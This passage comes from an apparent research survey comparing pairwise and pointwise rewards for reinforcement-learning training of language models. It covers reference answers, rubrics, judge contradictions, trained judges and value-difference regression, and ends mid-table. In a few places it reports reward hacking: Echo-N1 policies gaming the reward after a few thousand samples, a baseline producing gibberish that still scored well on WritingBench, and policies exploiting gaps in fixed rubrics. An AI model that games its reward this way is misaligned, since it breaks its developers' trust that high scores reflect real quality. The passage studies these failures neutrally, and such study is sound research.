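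*Echo-N1* (2025), a project on emotionally aware dialogue, also kept the same reward model and changed only how the reward was calculated from it. Reward hacking appeared after about 3,000 training samples when the reward was the raw score, and after about 4,000 when it was the probability of beating a reference answer.

### Which answer to compare with

Xu and colleagues varied n, the number of samples from which they chose the reference, and trained a smaller policy with each choice.

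| Reference answer | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Single sample | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Choosing the reference answer from more samples improves results up to n = 30. Xu and colleagues attribute the later decline to the pointwise reward model that chooses the reference, because with more samples, the top-scoring one is more likely to have been scored too high by mistake. The decline may be noise, since it is only half a point and comes mostly from reasoning, which fell from 43.3 to 39.9 between n = 30 and n = 50 while mathematics rose from 37.3 to 38.2.

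Using the worst of five samples as the reference worked better than using a single sample, which Xu and colleagues attribute to stability. A single sample may be excellent on one prompt and poor on the next, so a win probability of 0.5 means something different each time, whereas the worst of five is more consistently poor. An erratic reference therefore brings back the inconsistent scoring across prompts that comparing with a reference was supposed to fix. The evidence is again thin, since the single sample did better on three of the six skills.

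A reference can also be too hard to beat. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) collected several references for each writing prompt, from the starting policy and four stronger models, and ordered them by quality. The policy gets a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and after each win it is compared with the next stronger reference for that prompt. They included the starting policy's own response so that wins would not be too rare at first. With PPO, this method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on three writing benchmarks from 82.2 to 84.5.

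Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, take the reference from the policy's current rollouts. They had considered reusing a good response from an earlier round, but expected the policy to surpass it. For each prompt, they pick one rollout at random and compare the group with it. A response that beats the reference gets +1, any other gets −1, and they use these values directly as advantages. Since the reference comes from the same policy, wins and losses should roughly balance on average. In groups of 16, they discard the prompt if wins and losses differ by ten or more, because the chosen rollout was probably unusually good or bad.

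*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a similar scheme, but judges each pair in both orders and gives the reference rollout its average score across all the comparisons. This takes 14 judge calls for a group of eight rollouts.

Jia and colleagues' experiment is unusual because the pairwise judge was less accurate than the pointwise reward model, which had far more training data. On two sets of human preferences about Chinese writing, the judge chose correctly 57.5 and 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.7 and 62.8 per cent for the reward model. The pairwise run still produced the better policy on their own test set, where a model trained on human preferences gave the pairwise policy a score of 3.84 and the pointwise GRPO policy 2.83.

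That baseline, however, had begun to write gibberish, which still scored 8.87 on the public WritingBench, above the pairwise policy's 8.29. When both runs started from a supervised fine-tuned model, the results were much closer. The pairwise policy scored 3.93 on the internal test and 8.68 on WritingBench, while the pointwise policy scored 3.69 and 8.77. Human evaluators preferred the pairwise policy's text in 28 cases and the pointwise policy's in 18, with 120 ties, a difference that chance could easily produce. The experiment shows that a less accurate pairwise judge can train a competitive policy, but it does not isolate the judge's effect because the optimiser also changed.

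The same research group made a closer comparison the following year in *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Their system, OpenRS, uses an off-the-shelf language model, Qwen3-235B, as the judge. The judge identifies how a rollout differs from a reference drawn from its group of rollouts, writes weighted criteria suited to those differences, and scores the rollout from −2 to 2 on each. Code averages the scores and adds points for requirements that a program can check. In three separate runs, the researchers trained the same policy on the same data with pairwise OpenRS rewards, pointwise OpenRS rewards, and rewards from a conventional reward model.

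| Benchmark | Conventional reward model | Pointwise OpenRS | Pairwise OpenRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (many instructions at once) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (grading writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Of the 2.9-point improvement over the conventional reward model, 1.0 came with the use of OpenRS as a pointwise judge and 1.9 with the switch to pairs. That switch also improved the judging itself. Across four tests of agreement with preferred answers, OpenRS averaged 86.1 in pointwise form and 89.4 in pairwise form, partly because it could fit its criteria to each pair. JudgeMark-v2 alone accounts for about half of the 1.9 points, and the pairwise policy came last on EQ-Bench.

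### One reference or several

When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the reasoning has usually settled the outcome before the deciding word. The probability of that word is then close to 0 or 1 even when the two responses are nearly equal, so a reward based on it can't show how much better one response is. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring the probability and counting how many of several fixed answers, called anchors, each rollout beats. With eight anchors, the reward has nine possible values, which allows somewhat finer distinctions.

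The study used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, with judges built from the same base model and preference labels. The generative judge also learned from written explanations of those labels. The win probability was computed against the current policy's greedy response, while the anchors came from a fixed policy. The table gives results for policies that reason before they answer.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
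|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Win probability, judge reasons first | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Win probability, no reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
| Number of anchors beaten | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Number of other rollouts beaten | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |

The win probability from the judge that answers without reasoning, which is the closest to the judge in Pairwise-RL, beat the pointwise Bradley-Terry score on all five benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.9 points. When the judge reasoned first, the win probability lost on three of the five. Counting wins over anchors did much better than either, but it took more judge calls per rollout and replaced a moving reference with fixed ones. Wang and colleagues did not test a win probability averaged over the same anchors, which would show whether the gain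 came from discarding the probabilities or from the extra comparisons.

Comparing rollouts with anchors also worked slightly better than comparing them with one another. In ArenaRL, by contrast, ranking rollouts against a single reference scored about five points lower than a full round-robin. The number of references may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues got most of the benefit with 8 or 16 anchors. With 256, performance levelled off or fell slightly, which they suspected was because many anchors were near-duplicates.

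## The case for scoring each response on its own

Pointwise rewards take fewer judge calls than comparing every pair, and they do not depend on which other responses the policy sampled. Pointwise scores also cannot contradict one another, as pairwise verdicts do when a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Cost and independence

*Think Before You Score* argues that scoring a group of responses takes fewer judge calls than comparing them in pairs. The three image generators in its experiments each sampled 24 images per prompt. Scoring a group of G images takes G calls, or 24 in this case, while comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2, or 276. A developer with a fixed number of calls can therefore explore more responses by using scores. For example, comparing every pair among eight rollouts takes 28 calls, which is enough to score 28 rollouts, or to score the same eight three times each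 and average the results. However, generating extra rollouts also takes compute, and for long agent runs it may take more than the judging does.

Pointwise scoring saves less against pairwise schedules that use fewer comparisons, such as a single reference or a seeded knockout, but *Think Before You Score* points out that these make a response's reward depend on what it is compared with. In a knockout, a good rollout that faces the best of its group in the first round can finish below a worse one that faced a weak opponent. Pointwise scores also arrive sooner, because the judge can score the first rollouts while the policy is still generating the rest, whereas a knockout cannot start its second round until the first has ended.

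Scores can also show that a whole group of responses is good or bad. Suppose four rollouts all score 7 out of 10 on a prompt where the policy used to average 5. In PPO, a value function that still predicts 5 gives every rollout an advantage of about +2, so the optimiser reinforces all of them. GRPO gives each of them an advantage of zero. Win rates within the group would not reflect the improvement under either optimiser. Comparison with a fixed reference would, but only until the policy beat that reference almost every time.

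Developers who use GRPO can still use the level of the scores outside the optimiser, for example to check that training is working or to drop prompts that the policy has mastered. They can also have GRPO divide by a global standard deviation instead of each group's own, as *Think Before You Score* did for two of its image generators. A group whose scores differ by 0.02 then produces much smaller advantages than a group whose scores differ by 0.5. This avoids much of the magnified noise that ArenaRL blames on pointwise scoring. The change doesn't help with ranks, because they have the same spread in every group of a given size. Using a global standard deviation also requires scores that mean roughly the same thing on different prompts, which a Bradley-Terry reward model does not guarantee.

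### Comparisons that contradict one another

A pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that cannot occur when each response has its own score. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They took responses to the AlpacaEval instructions from three models at a time and had a judge compare each pair in both orders, twice per order. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4 per cent of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8 per cent when all three were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21 to 23 per cent, whichever models it compared. Tossing a coin for each verdict would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

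Rollouts from one policy are usually close in quality, so the higher figure for GPT-4-Turbo is more relevant to training. However, both judges are old, and stronger judges seem to have this problem less. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise found fewer contradictions with GPT-4o than with Llama 3.1 8B.

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each response wins once in a round-robin, and all three receive the same reward. Comparing each response with a reference can do more damage. If C is the reference, B beats it and A loses to it, so B receives a higher reward than A even though the judge prefers A to B.

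A judge can contradict itself even about a single pair when the order is swapped. In *Think Before You Score*, Qwen3.5-9B changed its preference on 54.7 per cent of image pairs after a swap, and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so on 25.5 per cent. A weak judge may still fail to tell images apart when it scores them separately. When Qwen3.5-9B scored generated images one at a time, it gave equal scores to 41 per cent of the pairs in one test set and 57 per cent in another. A tie does less harm than a wrong verdict, but it doesn't teach the policy which image was better.

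A consistent judge can still be biased, so consistency is a reason to prefer pointwise rewards only if scores are about as accurate as comparisons. Much of the recent work on pointwise judges tries to make their scores that accurate.

### Scoring with written criteria

A judge that must simply rate a response from 1 to 10 has to decide for itself what a good response contains. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the judge a rubric instead. For each prompt, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version, the judge marks each criterion c_j as met (1) or unmet (0), and code computes the weighted share

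r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j,

where an essential criterion has a weight w_j of 1 and an optional one 0.3. In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This second version trained the better policies overall, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of choosing fixed weights.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others. The rubric runs in the table use the single rating.

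| What the judge had when it rated a response | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
| A rubric that a model wrote with the reference answer | 35.9 |

The reference answer alone added 7.8 points, the rubric alone added 8.1, and using the reference to write the rubric added 12.0. The judge in the last run scored responses without access to the reference answer, yet the resulting policy was better than the one trained with a judge that could compare each response with the reference. A good answer may therefore be more useful for writing criteria than for direct comparison.

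HealthBench scores answers against rubrics, so policies trained with rubrics have an advantage on it. The gain on GPQA, a multiple-choice test, was smaller. In separate experiments on larger sets of medical and scientific prompts, rubrics produced relative gains over the bare rating of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA. They did slightly better than the rating with a reference answer.

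With the same judge model and optimiser, the final score in these pointwise runs ranged from 23.9 to 35.9 depending on the judge's input. A pairwise method that beats a bare rating may therefore only have beaten a weak pointwise judge. These runs cannot show which format is better, because none of them rewarded a rollout for beating other rollouts.

### Using comparisons to write the criteria

A rubric written before training cannot cover everything the policy will do, and the policy may learn to exploit the gaps. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, so two answers that mention it both get full marks, although one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. A model that compares the answers side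 by side can identify this difference and turn it into a new criterion.

Their method does this throughout training. For each prompt, it pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control policy, which is either the initial model or the policy from the previous step. The language model o3-mini lists the meaningful differences within each pair and writes weighted criteria for any that the prompt's human-written rubric misses. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric. GPT-4.1 mini then checks each rollout separately against the enlarged rubric, and GRPO uses the resulting score as the reward, so the comparisons affect the reward only through the criteria they add.

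Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts for the first three measures below and on expert science and mathematics prompts for GPQA. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to a fixed model's.

| Reward | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | AlpacaEval, length-corrected (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
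| Single rating | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Fixed human rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| With criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| With criteria from comparisons, initial model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| With criteria from comparisons, previous step as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The new criteria improved on the fixed rubric in every column. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, falls to 2.4 after correction for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA is about four more correct answers out of 198.

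Criteria from comparisons also did better than criteria from single responses. But in the single-response run, o3-mini received only an answer from the initial model, so it could not adjust the criteria to new behaviors that the policy picked up in training. The comparison method gave it current responses as well as pairs, and either difference could explain the better results. Rezaei and colleagues did not train a policy on pairwise rewards, so their experiment shows that comparisons can improve a rubric, but not whether the same comparisons would have worked better as rewards. The method also makes pointwise scoring less independent, because the criteria for a response depend on what else the policy sampled.

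### Training the scorer on pairs

Developers can also use comparisons to train the judge, as they do with Bradley-Terry reward models, and then have it score responses one at a time. Three methods from 2026 apply this approach to judges that write an assessment before giving a score, using largely the same procedure. For each pair in which one response is known to be better, the judge evaluates each response several times without seeing the other. It earns a reward for each evaluation that scores the better response above the worse one's average score, or the worse response below the better one's average. The judge learns from these rewards through reinforcement learning, and afterwards needs only one response at a time.

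Averaging the opposing scores makes the reward less noisy. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, prove that with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ and a true difference of Δ between the responses, an evaluation falls on the correct side with probability

Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n))),

where n is the number of opposing scores and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. If Δ equals σ, the probability is 76 per cent with one opposing score and 81 per cent with four.

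A more obvious reward would be the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins, given the two scores. *IRPM* and *Think Before You Score* both tried this and found that the judge learns to push scores towards the ends of the scale. This happens because the probability keeps rising as the scores move apart, even when their order is already correct. In the IRPM experiments, training collapsed. An all-or-nothing reward stops growing once the order is right, so the judge can give middling scores to middling responses.

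### IRPM against pairwise judges

The IRPM judge is Qwen3-32B trained on about 21,000 human comparisons. It writes a critique and then a score from 0 to 10. If annotators marked a preference as strong, a score must exceed the opposing response's average score by a full point to earn the reward.

To compare judges as sources of reward, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same prompts with each judge and tested it on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose from 47.9 to 54.0 per cent with IRPM, more than with the pairwise judge RRM or with Skywork, a Bradley-Terry reward model. IRPM outperformed RM-R1, another pairwise judge, only when it scored every rollout four times and the scores were averaged, which raised accuracy to 56.6 per cent.

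For a group of eight rollouts, RRM compares each one with four others, which takes 32 calls, while IRPM needs 8. IRPM also performed better than RRM. The result against RM-R1 is less clear. The following times are for IRPM with one score per rollout.

| Judge | Training the judge (hours) | Training the policy (hours) | Judging, per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 21 | 38 | 133 |
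| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 60 | 108 | 560 |
| IRPM | 82 | 47 | 210 |

IRPM took 129 hours in total, and RM-R1 took 168. But the version of IRPM that trained a better policy than RM-R1 makes four times as many calls, which could cancel out the time saved. The experiments therefore don't show that any one version of IRPM both runs faster than RM-R1 and trains a better policy.

The judges differed in more than format. RRM, for example, learned from 420,000 examples, twenty times as many as IRPM. The paper also includes a closer comparison, in which a pairwise judge and IRPM both start from Qwen3-32B and learn from the same data. On two tests of judging, the pairwise judge averaged 77.7 per cent and IRPM 77.1, while a Bradley-Terry model reached 71.6. This comparison covers only the judges' accuracy and includes no policies trained with them. MMLU-Pro questions also have correct answers, so IRPM's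 success there is little evidence of how well it would work for the travel plans and essays for which other researchers recommend pairwise comparisons.

Ties remain a weakness of scores on a short scale. IRPM gave both responses the same score in 8.2 per cent of test pairs. Averaging two scores per response reduced this to 2.3 per cent, and averaging eight to 0.5 per cent.

### Rubric-ARROW

Jiang and colleagues deal with ties without extra calls. Instead of marking each criterion 1 or 0, their system, Rubric-ARROW, uses the probability the judge gives to "true" minus the probability it gives to "false". The judge is one of two models built from Qwen3-8B. It decides whether a response meets each criterion in a rubric, which the other model writes after reading the prompt. Hard requirements have a weight of 3 and general principles a weight of 1.

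Suppose a rubric has one requirement and one principle, and two responses satisfy both. With ordinary marks, they tie at 1. If the judge is 99 per cent sure that the first response meets the requirement and 80 per cent sure that the second does, the margins are 0.98 and 0.60. If the margin for the principle is 0.90 for both, the scores become 0.96 and 0.68.

These finer scores helped more on InfoBench, a test of following instructions, than on IFBench. On InfoBench, the margins correctly settled 98 of 140 ties, compared with 63 for random numbers. On IFBench, they correctly settled 68 of 115, compared with 67 for random numbers. The margins also overturned some correct verdicts. Compared with tossing a coin for each tie, they raised accuracy by about five points on InfoBench and half a point on IFBench.

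After supervised training on labels from GPT-5 mini, Jiang and colleagues trained the two models in turn on preference pairs. The judge learns by the procedure above. The rubric writer receives a reward when its rubric leads the judge to score the preferred response higher, with a small bonus for brevity. They then used several judges to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. The table gives the mean of IFEval's four measures.

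| Source of the reward | IFEval | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| RM-R1 (pairwise judge) | 78.4 | 53.2 | 42.7 |
| Skywork (Bradley-Terry) | 77.9 | 50.5 | 45.6 |
| Rubric-ARROW, supervised stage only | 79.0 | 51.4 | 44.9 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 80.7 | 50.9 | 49.3 |

Training the scorer on pairs improved the policy on IFEval and on length-corrected AlpacaEval, which is direct evidence for the compromise. The comparison with RM-R1 is weaker evidence about formats, because Jiang and colleagues do not explain how they turned its pairwise verdicts into rewards, and a poor conversion could have hurt the policy. The policy trained with RM-R1 also led on raw AlpacaEval but fell well behind after the length correction, which suggests that it wrote longer answers.

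Rubric-ARROW judged 100 examples in 28 seconds, while the 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 took 171 and 260 seconds. The RM-R1 times come from an earlier paper, so they may reflect other differences in the set-up.

The same paper contains a result that favours comparisons. In one setup, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite applied them, both without special training. The pair averaged 71.3 per cent on tests of judging when comparing responses and 42.1 per cent when scoring them singly. Ties probably explain much of this gap. When Qwen3-8B, also without special training, filled both roles, the figures were 58.9 and 57.3. Rubric-ARROW reached 73.1 with single scores, so training can make a pointwise judge competitive. But a developer who prompts an existing model without training it may get better results from comparisons.

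### Think Before You Score

The image judge in *Think Before You Score*, built from Qwen3.5-9B, writes a checklist for each image, answers yes or no to every item and then gives a score from 0 to 10. It learned this procedure from about 48,000 annotated examples and then trained on about 4,000 pairs. The rate of ties fell from 41 to 12 per cent on one test set and from 57 to 21 on another. Most of the improvement in accuracy came before the training on pairs, which raised accuracy on those two sets only from 70.1 to 71.2 per cent and from 65.8 to 67.9, but from 53.0 to 58.2 on one test of image editing.

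Using the finished judge's scores as rewards improved image generators. BAGEL, an open image model, rose from 75.6 to 81.4 on a test of long, detailed prompts, while another reward method, AlphaGRPO, reached 78.1. But the experiments did not include a generator trained on pairwise rewards, or one trained with the judge as it was before it learned from pairs. The paper therefore shows that the pairwise stage made the judge more accurate, but not that it led to a better policy.

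It also provides some evidence that pointwise scores need not bunch together as a policy improves. After 300 steps of training an image editor, the within-group spread of scores had fallen by 15 per cent with this judge and by 51 per cent with EditScore, a pointwise judge eight times its size. The two resulting editors scored almost the same, at 4.52 and 4.51 on one benchmark and 8.33 and 8.31 on another, so preserving more of the spread brought no visible gain in quality.

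## The case that neither format is better in general

A third position is that the better format depends on the data. Lee and colleagues start from a dataset in which every response has a numerical reward, such as a rating or a verifier's score. A developer can fit a reward model to those numbers directly, or to the differences between responses to the same prompt. Both methods use the same labels, so any gap between them comes from how the model learns. Lee and colleagues find that neither method is always better, and that the outcome depends on how much the level of grading shifts from prompt to prompt and how much the responses to one prompt differ in the features that determine quality.

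### Values and differences

Let f(x, a) be the reward model's score for response a to prompt x, and let r be the reward in the data. Value regression (VR) chooses the f that minimises the average of

(f(x, a_j) − r_j)²

over all responses. Value difference regression (VDR) minimises the average of

[(f(x, a_j) − f(x, a_k)) − (r_j − r_k)]²

over all pairs of responses to the same prompt. Unlike a win or a loss, this target keeps the size of each difference.

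The analysis assumes that the expected reward has two parts:

r*(x, a) = f*(x, a) + b*(x).

The reward model can represent f*, but it may be unable to represent b*, an offset that depends only on the prompt. A harsh grader or a hard question could produce such an offset. The offset doesn't change which response to a prompt is better, so a reward model that misses it completely can still rank the responses to each prompt correctly.

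Suppose an answer deserves one mark for each relevant point it makes. A harsh grader takes one mark off every answer to prompt 1, and a lenient grader adds five marks to every answer to prompt 2.

| Answer | Relevant points (f*) | Offset (b*) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer A | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Prompt 2, answer C | 1 | +5 | 6 |
| Prompt 2, answer D | 2 | +5 | 7 |

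The reward model fits a straight line with the number of points as its only input. VR's best line is 8 − 1.4 × points, because the harsh grader happened to mark the answers with more points. The model therefore ranks the worse answer higher for both prompts, and more data with the same pattern would not correct it. VDR compares A with B and C with D. In both pairs, one extra point adds one mark, so the slope is 1 and the ranking is right. If the harsh grader had marked strong and weak answers equally often, the offsets would have made VR's estimate noisier without biasing it.

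Subtracting one response's score from another's removes only an offset that is the same for every response to a prompt. A grader who halves all the gaps between scores, or who is harsh only on long answers, also distorts the differences. Lee and colleagues leave open how well their assumption describes language models.

### What differencing costs

Without the offsets, each grade is the number of points plus a random error with variance σ². VR uses the differences between the two prompts as well as those within each, and its slope has a variance of σ²/5. VDR uses only the two differences within prompts, each spanning one point, so its slope has a variance of σ², losing four fifths of the information. The loss grows as the responses to a prompt become more alike. If the two answers in each pair differed by a tenth of a point, VDR's variance would be 100σ².

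Lee and colleagues derive upper bounds on the error of each method. They first subtract each prompt's average, so only errors in the gaps between responses count. The data contain N_x prompts with N_a responses each, or N responses in total. The bounds below omit constants, and those for linear models also omit logarithmic factors.

| Reward model | Bound for VR | Bound for VDR |
|---|---|---|
| One of K candidate functions | 2ε + [(M² + MR)/N_x + σ²/N] L | [M²/N_x + (σ² + MR)/N] L |
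| Linear in d features | ε + e₁d/N_x + e₂d/N_x² + σ²d/N + R²α²d/N² | σ²d′/N + R²α′²d′/N² |

The misfit ε is the smallest average squared error that any available function could achieve on the expected rewards. It is 1.8 in the grading example. It appears only in the bounds for VR, and more data does not reduce it. M is the largest score a candidate function can give, R is the largest reward, and L grows with the logarithm of K.

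With a finite list of candidates, VDR has the better error bound because it avoids the misfit and because its term containing R shrinks as the number of responses grows, whereas VR's shrinks only with the number of prompts. With eight responses per prompt, the term is eight times smaller for VDR but unchanged for VR. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error, but Lee and colleagues also construct a problem on which, with enough prompts, VDR almost certainly attains the best available reward and VR almost certainly falls short of it.

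For linear models, the comparison can go either way. Both e₁ and e₂ are further measures of misfit, and they are zero when ε is zero. d′ is the number of feature directions that vary among responses to the same prompt, so it is never larger than d. The factor α measures how extreme the features can be compared with their typical spread, and α′ measures the same for feature differences within a prompt.

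Two of the paper's examples show how much these factors can differ. In the first, there is one prompt, and a response's single feature is 2 with probability p and 1 otherwise. When p is 1 per cent, α is about 2 and α′ about 7, because the two responses in nearly every pair are identical and VDR learns nothing from such pairs. In the second, a rare feature belongs to the prompt, while the responses vary evenly. With the same p, α is about 7 and α′ about 1.4, because VR has to estimate the rare feature's effect and VDR does not.

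These factors appear only in terms that shrink with the square of N, so their influence fades quickly as data accumulate. But VR may keep an advantage in the main noise term. When there is no misfit, a sharper version of VR's bound makes that term no larger than VDR's, which is consistent with the fivefold gap in the grading example.

### The toy problem

Lee and colleagues tested the trade-off on an artificial problem with eight possible responses to each prompt. Four are equally good and four equally bad, depending on the prompt. The data favour one of these halves on each prompt, whether or not it is the better one. Each training set had 200 prompts with eight sampled responses each. The table shows VR's regret minus VDR's, where regret is the reward lost by choosing the response with the highest predicted score instead of the best one. Positive numbers mean VDR had lower regret. The offset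 is given relative to the typical size of the true reward.

| Share of samples from the rarer half | No offset | Offset 0.5 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.8390 | −0.8154 | −0.7472 | −0.5686 |
| 2% | −0.0040 | +0.0188 | +0.0813 | +0.2485 |
| 10% | −0.0007 | +0.0157 | +0.0592 | +0.1978 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | +0.0002 | +0.0012 | +0.0045 |

Choosing at random would lose about 0.84. VDR does no better than that in the first row, where the data never include the rarer half, because no comparison pairs a good response with a bad one. A few such comparisons are enough for it to perform well. At 2 per cent, only about 30 of the 200 prompts include samples from both halves, yet VR's advantage without an offset is just 0.004, and an offset a quarter the size of the true reward cancels it. Choosing VDR therefore risks little here and can gain a lot, except where the data contain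 no informative comparisons.

Variety among responses helps VDR only if the responses differ in something that affects quality. In another test, Lee and colleagues kept the 2 per cent sampling, with no offset, but made quality depend on a feature that varied freely within each prompt. Both methods then had a regret of 0.0003.

A developer rarely knows how large the offsets are. Lee and colleagues also tried a weighted mixture of the two losses, choosing the weight by how well the model predicted differences on held-out prompts. The mixture's regret stayed close to the better method's wherever the data included both halves. It failed where one half was missing, because the problem did not show up in the held-out differences either.

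### The language-model tests

For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B to sample 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from seven datasets of conversation, mathematics, programming and summarisation. Three existing reward models supplied the numerical rewards. VR and VDR each trained a linear scorer on the language model's internal representation of the responses to 800 prompts, then picked a response to each of the other 200.

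With 64 or more labelled responses per prompt, VDR had lower regret under all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7, 13.0 and 24.0 per cent. It had no consistent lead with 2 to 32 responses, a range that covers most human-labelled data, including InstructGPT's. The result therefore matters most to developers who can label cheaply with a model. The experiment also doesn't show whether prompt-level offsets or something else caused the gain.

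A second test used the learned scores to guide a search through solution steps for competition mathematics problems. Here the pairwise method used a Bradley-Terry loss to learn only which step was better. With a linear scorer, it solved 16 of 100 problems and VR solved 15. With a small neural network, it solved 13 and VR solved 10. Each figure comes from a single search run, so these differences are almost no evidence that either method is better.

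These experiments studied how a reward model learns from a fixed dataset, and none trained a policy with PPO or GRPO. Both VR and VDR would give an optimiser a pointwise reward. The benefit of removing offsets may not carry over to online training, because GRPO already subtracts each group's mean. The theory supports pairwise training of a judge under some conditions, but it does not settle which reward format to use.

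### Earlier experiments with policies

Two older studies did train policies, but they too varied how the reward model learned, not the form of the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A reward model learned from comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long, and the agent learned from that model's scores. In one variation, the reward model learned to predict each clip's true total reward instead of which clip had the higher total. Software supplied error-free labels for both versions, so human reliability did not affect the comparison.

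Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the rewards, which varied so widely that exact totals were hard to predict. This problem is different from a prompt-level offset. Rescaling the totals might have reduced it, but they did not test this. On Atari, they clipped the rewards, so the model had to predict little more than the sign. Neither kind of training was consistently better there, though the two gave very different results on individual games.

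*Relative Value Learning* (2026) leaves the rewards unchanged but replaces PPO's value function with a network that predicts the difference in value between two states. It reports competitive performance across Atari.

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested whether comparing is easier than rating, which SERL also assumes. Sixteen people rated 800 German-to-English translations from TED talks on a scale of 1 to 5, and fourteen others compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Comparing seemed slightly easier to the people doing it, who scored its ease at 5.7 out of 10, against 4.8 for rating.

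Comparisons were not clearly more reliable than ratings. Agreement between people, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. When Kreutzer and colleagues adjusted the ratings for each person's average and spread, agreement rose to 0.28. This correction resembles VDR's removal of offsets, but it removes the rater's offset instead of the prompt's and doesn't require pairs. People were more consistent with their own earlier judgements when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), but with so few raters the difference could easily be chance.

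Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, and used each to train a translation system. The starting system scored 27.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Ratings raised this to 28.1 and comparisons to 27.8. Human reliability probably explains little of the small advantage for ratings, because a similar gap appeared when software generated both sets of labels (28.2 against 27.8). Both reward models also learned mostly from automatically scored translations, with human labels as a supplement.

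Theory explains why such results could go either way. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found in online experiments that comparisons were usually faster and less noisy than scores, but that each one carried less information. The better format depends on whether the lower noise makes up for the lost information. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) derives thresholds for this trade-off, which depend on the noise levels and the range of the true values but not on the number of items or judgements. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, reach a similar conclusion about learning a policy from fixed data. Preferences have the better guarantee if ratings are extremely biased, but no provable advantage if both kinds of label are equally biased and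 uncertain.

### Newer comparisons on matched data

Few datasets contain both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Nvidia released one, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two responses.

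| Training of the reward model | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
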